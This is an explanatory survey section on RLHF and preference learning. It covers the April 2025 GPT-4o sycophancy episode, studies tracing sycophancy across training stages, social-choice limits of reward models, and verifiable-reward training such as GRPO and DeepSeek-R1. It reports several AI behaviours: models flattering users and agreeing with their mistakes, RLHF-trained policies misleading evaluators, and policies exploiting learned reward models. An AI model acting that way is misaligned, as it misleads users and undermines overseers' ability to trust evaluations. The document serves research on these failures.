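In the LessWrong version of the critique, the critics say they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiments do show that evaluators can do worse when training rewards plausibility or passing simple tests. But the rewards carried unusually little information about correctness, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

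### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes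 that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The weights matter because training adds the signals into one score. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and the user-feedback signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. With weights of 80% on the main signal and 20% on user feedback, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, so the policy learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed. These figures are invented because OpenAI did not give the real ones.

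The tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. OpenAI's release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. The user trial relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to revealing that users liked them for the wrong reasons.

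OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and treat problems such as deception or unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to add an early testing phase for volunteers and give more weight to expert testers' opinions. In the first post, OpenAI had promised to favour long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The posts give no results from these commitments.

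OpenAI called its account of the cause an early assessment. Neither post compares models trained with and without the thumbs data, so its contribution remains uncertain. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the sycophantic behaviour but does not test what caused it.

Data from other sources make the explanation plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked how agreeable the preferred answers were in three sets of human comparisons. When Chatbot Arena users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. Like the thumbs data, these votes came from ordinary users, though on a different website.

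### Which stage of training is responsible

The same study by researchers at Meta also gives reasons not to blame preference data too much. Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade whether each claim deserved agreement. Across all claims, agreeable answers were favoured by 10.6 points in Anthropic's comparisons, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set collected in five countries to represent diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims. On mistaken moral or personal claims, Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

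*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage. One test counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Another counted how often it sided with the user's opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third looked for flattery and evasion in personal advice.

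| Test and model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Gives up correct answers, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Gives up correct answers, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
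| Sides with opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Flatters in personal advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The pretrained models already sided with users' opinions more than 70% of the time. Flattery in personal advice increased between the pretrained and final models, but nearly all of the increase had appeared by the end of SFT. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage that used verifiable rewards. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning and concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contributed.

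Yang and colleagues looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Examples from SFT and preference training activated it to a similar degree, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. This evidence is suggestive but does not prove cause. In all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did, so preference training still favoured agreement.

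The results do not rule out RLHF as a cause of sycophancy. Language models that had already undergone preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy that appears at the SFT stage may come from that earlier training. The models tested also had at most 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used DPO or a related method rather than PPO against a reward model.

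*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) raises a problem with the first test. How often a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly the user's claim affects it and on its initial confidence, and training after pretraining mostly affects its confidence. If an objection lowers the log odds of the original answer by 2, a model that gave the answer a probability of 95% still gives it 72%, but a model that started at 80% drops to 35% and switches. The falling rates in the table's first three rows could therefore mean that SFT made the models more confident rather than less deferential.

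### Current models and user profiles

Agreement can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to invite agreement that the facts did not support. When they added a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, the average rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. Every model showed an increase, with the smallest in Claude 4.6 Opus (0.3 points) and the largest in GPT-4o Mini (21.4 points). Adding someone else's profile instead made little difference.

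Without a profile, sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the 14 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but nothing newer. On average, models agreed inappropriately with users who seemed closed to disagreement 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. Because the profiles and messages were synthetic, the results show how sensitive the models are to such information, not how often real users receive bad answers.

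In 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants could summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for factual correction.

### Better labels and assisted judges

If judges' mistakes are part of the cause of sycophancy, better judgements should reduce it. To estimate by how much, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception. When the Claude 2 reward model chose the best reply, about 75% of its choices on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure fell to about 25%, presumably because in those cases none of the replies corrected the user.

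Real judges fall short of that ideal. Collecting several people's opinions on each pair removes individual mistakes but not misconceptions that most of them share. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more varied annotators and checking that the comparisons do not reward agreement with users most when the users are wrong. The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests the choice of people and instructions matters, although the two sets also contain different questions.

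When a language model replaces human raters, its grading instructions can reintroduce the bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each set of criteria, and on an opposite set that played the value down. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the criteria that promoted the values and 36.9% with the opposite criteria. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training. For 20 values picked at random, the direction of the gap varied.

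Another remedy restricts the policy instead of changing the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a rule that training may not increase agreement with the user's stated position. Among the policies that satisfy it, the method picks the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. The rule can stop training from amplifying sycophancy, but it does not remove the sycophancy that the model already learned from pretraining and SFT.

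Judges could also have help, for instance from a model that criticises the answer, writes test cases or argues the other side. Wen and colleagues recommended this approach in 2024 but did not try it, and noted that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. One method that seemed able to detect deception automatically had identified faulty programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs from the model that Wen and colleagues trained with PPO.

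## People who disagree and aims that conflict, from 2023

People can disagree about an answer without any of them being mistaken. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer response A to a prompt and 40% prefer response B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split with a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. If the reference policy assigns equal probability to the two responses, the best policy under a KL penalty gives A 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. This shift toward A hardly matters if the responses differ only by a synonym. But if they take different positions on a contested question, the 40% who prefer B get it only about 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

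The same gap would also appear if everyone wavered and chose A six times in ten. When most comparisons have only one labeler, as in InstructGPT, researchers can rarely tell from the data whether people firmly disagree or waver.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose three labelers rank three responses. One ranks them $a, b, c$, another $b, c, a$, and the last $c, a, b$. Each labeler is consistent, but their pooled choices form a cycle, since two of the three prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$. Scores that agreed with all three majorities would need $r_a > r_b > r_c > r_a$, which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

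*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can agree with every majority unless the preferences contain a Condorcet cycle, in which, for example, majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. Matching the exact percentages is harder, because in the Bradley–Terry model the percentages who prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ determine the percentage who prefer $a$ to $c$.

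It is less clear how often cycles occur. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the 2025 paper shows that the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of labelers grows, but this can't hold for every set of responses. If labelers rank three responses at random, the chance levels off at about 9% as more labelers are added. With a great many responses, far more trios could form a cycle, but a cycle among poor responses does not affect which response is best.

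### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when its labels conflict. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is or which instructions they were following. With $p(a,b)$ for the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of responses, the Borda count of a response is its average share against all of them:

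$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count if labelers compare all pairs equally often and the model can assign any score to any response. The main step is short. Where the loss is lowest, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

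$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the left side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score even though three of the five people rank blue first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these rankings gives red a score of 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. If the reference model gives each colour equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy answers "red" about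 95% of the time.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The theorem concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Unless such a rule simply follows one person, it cannot always both respect unanimous preferences and rank each pair of options without regard to the others. A rule that fails the second condition might rank blue above red when people prefer blue by 60% to 40%, but no longer do so once they are also asked about green.

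Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who prefer blue claim to like green second and red last, the totals become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and they get their first choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preference. In the opening example, this rule would choose A 60% of the time.

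Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that when the chatbot mentions the grant, 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit and 20% gain 10. The average benefit rises by 1.2 units, but four in five comparisons favor the answer without the grant, so the reward model scores the answer that mentions it 1.39 points lower.

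Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average benefit in every case from comparisons made by people whose preferences differ, even with unlimited data. The reward model ranks responses by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because low-income students differ greatly from the average on only one kind of answer. The researchers also don't consider average benefit the right target in every case, since it can let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

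### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a spread of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The loss when a labeler prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. An even split between two responses fits any spread as long as the means are equal, so the model has to learn the spread from many comparisons. A divisive response beats some generally popular responses and loses to some generally unpopular ones, and a wide spread explains both. The other version outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores.

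The researchers tested both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without telling the models which instruction each labeler had followed. They then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model and training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
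|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, both, ranked by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the spread of scores did not reduce the errors by itself, and ranking replies by their mean score did worse than an ordinary reward model. The improvement came from ranking each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises a reply that scores well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness. This suits safety, but on a political question it would favour the reply that offends the fewest people. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a policy against them.

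The spread can also reveal that a dataset mixes different standards. In the version of the model with a mean and a spread, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could notice this drop without knowing its cause. The model does not show who disagrees, or whether the people who like one response also like another.

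### Training against a rival policy

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the score for each response. Their preference model reads two responses together and predicts the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can therefore represent a cycle. The policy they look for does as well as possible against its toughest rival:

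$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Two copies of this policy form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can win more often by changing its own behaviour. A KL penalty on both sides keeps the policies near a reference policy and makes the equilibrium unique.

In one of the paper's examples, one type of person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, a second prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and a third prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, $y_1$ gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the other two. Maximising the reward without a penalty then gives $y_1$ every time. Even with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the best policy gives $y_1$ about 82% of the time. The Nash policy without a penalty gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 35% each and $y_3$ 30%, and small changes in the population change these shares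 only slightly.

This evenness depends on the cycle. In the opening example, the Nash policy without a penalty gives A every time, because any policy that sometimes gives B loses to one that never does. The Nash policy follows majorities more closely than a Borda count does, and would answer "blue" in the colour example, but it does not protect a minority.

In training, the policy and a rival each generate a response. The rival is a blend of the current policy and the starting one. The reward is the predicted preference for the policy's response over the rival's, minus one half and minus the KL penalty. Each update still uses one number per response, but that number now also depends on the rival's response.

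Munos and colleagues tried this on the Reddit summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. The best Nash version beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A version that competed only against itself won 48.9%, and one that competed only against the starting model won 14.8%. The researchers say they were not trying to show that their method is better, because the preference and reward models may differ in quality and they had not tuned the settings closely. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible source of instability in the self-play version and added a step to stabilise it.

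### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do aim to protect minorities. They learn a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and train the policy to raise the lowest average among the groups:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the 60% group in the opening example scores A at 1 and B at 0, and the 40% group does the reverse, the best policy gives each response half the time.

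Researchers often don't know which group a labeler belongs to, so the method infers it. It starts with several reward models and assigns each labeler to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its labelers' choices and repeats both steps. In tests with two groups, every labeler was in the right group after four rounds.

Those users were simulated by GPT-4, which followed different instructions for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio between the groups, trained a single reward model on the mixture, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO. GPT-4 then compared the policy's answers with the original model's according to each group's preferences:

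| Training data | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Policy win rate, larger group | Policy win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min, two rewards | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

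At a ratio of only 2 to 1, the single reward model did worse than chance for the smaller group. The benefit of max-min training is less certain. Its reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fair comparison is with the first row. Max-min beat that baseline by about 1 to 8 points across three pairs of groups, but the test used only 50 prompts.

The objective also requires a zero point for each group's scores, which comparisons do not supply. Adding 10 to all of one group's Bradley–Terry scores fits its comparisons equally well but can make another group the worst-off. One way to set the zeros is to give the reference policy an average score of 0 in every group. Someone also has to decide which groups count, since a group with 1% of people has as much influence as one with 99% once it is the worst-off.

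### Separate rewards and limits

Aims can conflict, just as people can. Anthropic's labelers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and a developer who keeps the labels apart can train a reward model on each. The simplest way to use both models is to take a weighted sum of their scores. *MPO* (2025) shows that max-min training amounts to optimising such a sum with the least favourable weights.

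Another option is to maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm, $c$, below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{help}}(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

In practice, training can maximise $r_{\text{help}} - \lambda c$, raising $\lambda$ when harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm falls below it. The policy again learns from one number, but the developer chooses the limit on harm and training finds $\lambda$.

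Suppose a careful reply scores 2 for helpfulness and causes harm 1% of the time, while a fuller reply scores 3 and causes harm 20% of the time. If the two aims are combined in a weighted sum, the fuller reply scores higher when $\lambda$, the weight on harm, is below about 5.3. With a 5% limit on average harm, the best policy gives the fuller reply about 21% of the time, which brings average harm up to the limit. A developer who wants every reply to stay below 5% has to apply the limit to each reply instead, and the policy then always gives the careful one.

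### Recording who prefers what

All these methods would benefit from more information about the labelers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. It had 1,500 participants from 75 countries, while InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. The participants included two samples of 300 people, one for the UK and one for the US, chosen to match each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity.

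*PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised training, describes how the researchers collected it. Participants first described their values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then talked with language models about subjects including contested moral and cultural questions. In the opening turn, they rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and participants rated two of its replies at each later turn.

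The profiles make some hidden context available to a model, and the ratings indicate how strongly people feel, which a choice between two replies does not. But people use scales differently, as OpenAI found with marks out of ten, so a 90 from one participant may mean the same as a 70 from another. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, which limits how well the sample can represent its 75 countries.

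### The cost to the average user

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much benefit training loses when it uses comparisons from people who disagree. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Each person chooses between two responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the gap in utilities multiplied by a constant, here called $k$. At $k = 5$, someone with the largest possible gap picks the response they prefer 99.3% of the time.

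The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the benefit they could have had. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

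when there are many responses, even with unlimited people. At $k = 5$ this is about 2.5.

As a numerical example of the population in their proof, suppose 20% of people have a utility of 1 for response $a$ and 0 for every other response, while the other 80% have a utility of 0 for $a$ and 0.1 for every other response. At $k = 5$, the minority chooses $a$ 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so $a$ wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also split evenly against each other. The data therefore doesn't distinguish $a$ from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

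Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a limit on KL divergence. Without the limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of that bound, or 6.4 at $k = 5$, and its worst case grows at least in proportion to $k$. With the limit, it can grow exponentially in $k$. In the proof, labelers compare responses $a$ and $b$ mostly with a third response, $c$, which the policy can hardly ever produce. The scores for $a$ and $b$ then depend on how often each beats $c$. A tiny minority that loves $b$ can raise $b$'s score above $a$'s, so the policy chooses $b$ even though $a$ has far higher average utility.

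This example requires the compared outputs to differ greatly from what the policy writes. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, which were probably close to its reference policy, so the exponential result has little bearing on InstructGPT. It is more relevant to projects that train on comparisons between other models' outputs. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyze this mismatch in finer detail and defend RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner". Their analysis is of a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

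Good average results can hide poor results for one group, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) asks whether the best guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once. A reward model can fail even a weaker requirement, unanimity: if everyone ranks $a$ above $b$, the reward must too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies this requirement to rewards that are linear functions of a response's features. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that Bradley–Terry fitting does not always meet it. The failure comes from the restriction to linear functions. When the model can give any score to any response and labelers compare all pairs equally often, a response that everyone ranks higher also has a higher Borda count.

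### Whether one number can express any goal

A broader dispute is whether a scalar reward can express every goal. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver and colleagues argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021), defending separate objectives. One practical advantage is that a developer with the separate values can change the balance later, whereas a single total does not show how much each objective contributed.

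Bowling and colleagues worked out the exact conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). Under four assumptions about what the claim means, a reward function can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies four of them as those that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive expected utility:

1. Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other.
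2. Transitivity: if $a$ is at least as good as $b$, and $b$ as $c$, then $a$ is at least as good as $c$.
3. Independence: mixing two outcomes with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if $a$ is better than $b$ and $b$ better than $c$, some gamble between $a$ and $c$ is exactly as good as $b$.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same first step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed discount factor.

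Some reasonable aims break these axioms. A majority cycle breaks transitivity. Someone who thinks honesty and kindness cannot be ranked against each other rejects completeness. An absolute rule against lying breaks continuity, because a more helpful answer would never justify even a tiny chance of a lie. The max-min objective breaks independence because, in the opening example, it rates "always A" and "always B" as equally bad but a coin toss between them as better than either. The fifth axiom matters less for systems like InstructGPT, which gave one reward for a whole response.

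A goal that a scalar reward can express may still be impossible to learn from comparisons. Raising the average benefit to students satisfies all the axioms of Bowling and colleagues' theorem, so a suitable reward exists for the college chatbot, but preference data would teach it to leave out the Pell Grant. The theorem therefore does not justify RLHF, and the failures of preference learning do not show that scalar rewards are inadequate in principle.

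### Settling trade-offs anyway

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish problems that better RLHF could solve from those that need another approach. They put the problem of representing a diverse society with a single reward function in the second category. The evidence supports this view for the methods most developers use. A single Bradley–Terry reward cannot represent cyclic preferences, does not record how strongly people feel, and did worse than guessing for the smaller of two simulated groups.

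The main reply is that any deployed model has to settle such conflicts somehow, because it gives one answer at a time and someone will prefer a different one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes all training that compresses different people's judgements into one reward model or policy as an implicit social choice. Nash learning, max-min training and random dictatorship are such choices too, so replacing the Borda count with one of them changes who loses but still leaves some people worse off. The reply is correct, but it does not justify leaving the choice to a loss function that nobody selected for its fairness. A developer who sets a weight, a limit or a list of groups at least makes a decision that others can examine.

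Some conflicts disappear if different users can get different answers. For example, a chatbot that asks about family income can mention the Pell Grant only to students who might qualify. This works when the answer mainly affects the person who asked, but not when the request could harm someone else. It is also risky, because giving models a profile of the user made them agree more often with that user's mistakes.

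## Rewards from checkable answers and rubrics, from 2024

When a task has a clearly right or wrong answer, such as solving an equation or writing a program that passes its tests, a few lines of code can compute the reward, without labelers or a reward model that predicts their choices. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced this approach under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR was the last stage of training for the Tülu 3 models. It followed the usual stages, in which the models imitated example responses and then learned from comparisons between the supervised model's responses and those of other models.

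In its simplest form, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy still trains on one number per response, but that number now comes from checking the answer rather than from a model's prediction of human preferences. Unlike a learned reward model, a program that checks whether an answer equals 117 stays reliable however much training changes the policy. The program checks only the answer, so a correct answer scores 1 whether it came from a careful derivation or a lucky guess.

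### Comparing responses within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without PPO's value function. Instead, it samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped ratio with a KL penalty.

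Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem and two are correct. If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct responses, including any mistaken steps, and lowers the probability of every token in the other six, including any correct steps.

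If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that learning stalls in such groups. They are common when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response. The share of groups with equal scores falls to 10% at a success rate of 25%, then rises to 66% at 95%. Developers therefore try to train on problems that the policy solves some of the time.

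Dividing by the standard deviation discards the scale of the rewards. If the two better responses had earned 0.1 instead of 1, their advantages would still be 1.73. This does no harm when the check is a reliable yes or no, but it magnifies small, inconsistent differences in partial credit from a grader. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post-training recipe from Amazon, compared runs with and without the division that were otherwise identical, on web research tasks where a language model graded the answers. At successive evaluations on held-out questions, the policy scored between 55.8% and 64.8% without the division and between 49.7% and 58.7% with it.

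### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing first stage

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to test whether a model needs supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They suspected that fine-tuning could hinder the model, because the answers people write often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

Their first model, R1-Zero, started directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. The researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had found that policies exploit such models in large-scale training and that retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing.

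Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each. The coefficient on the KL penalty was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to limit how far the policy could move over the whole run. After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, the model began to check and revise its work, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

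R1-Zero had no examples of such reasoning in post-training, but it may have had some in pretraining. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that a strong pretrained model can learn to reason at length without a separate SFT stage, but not that it could have done so without examples.

R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did less well at writing and general questions. For the finished model, R1, Guo and colleagues started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and returned to the usual order of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which they went through twice. The first round of fine-tuning used a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and the second used a broader set of examples.

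| Test | R1-Zero | R1, first SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Second RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended requests | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first SFT stage made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but about 19 points worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of that loss. The final mathematics score was barely higher than R1-Zero's, and the longer procedure mostly improved the scores in the other two rows.

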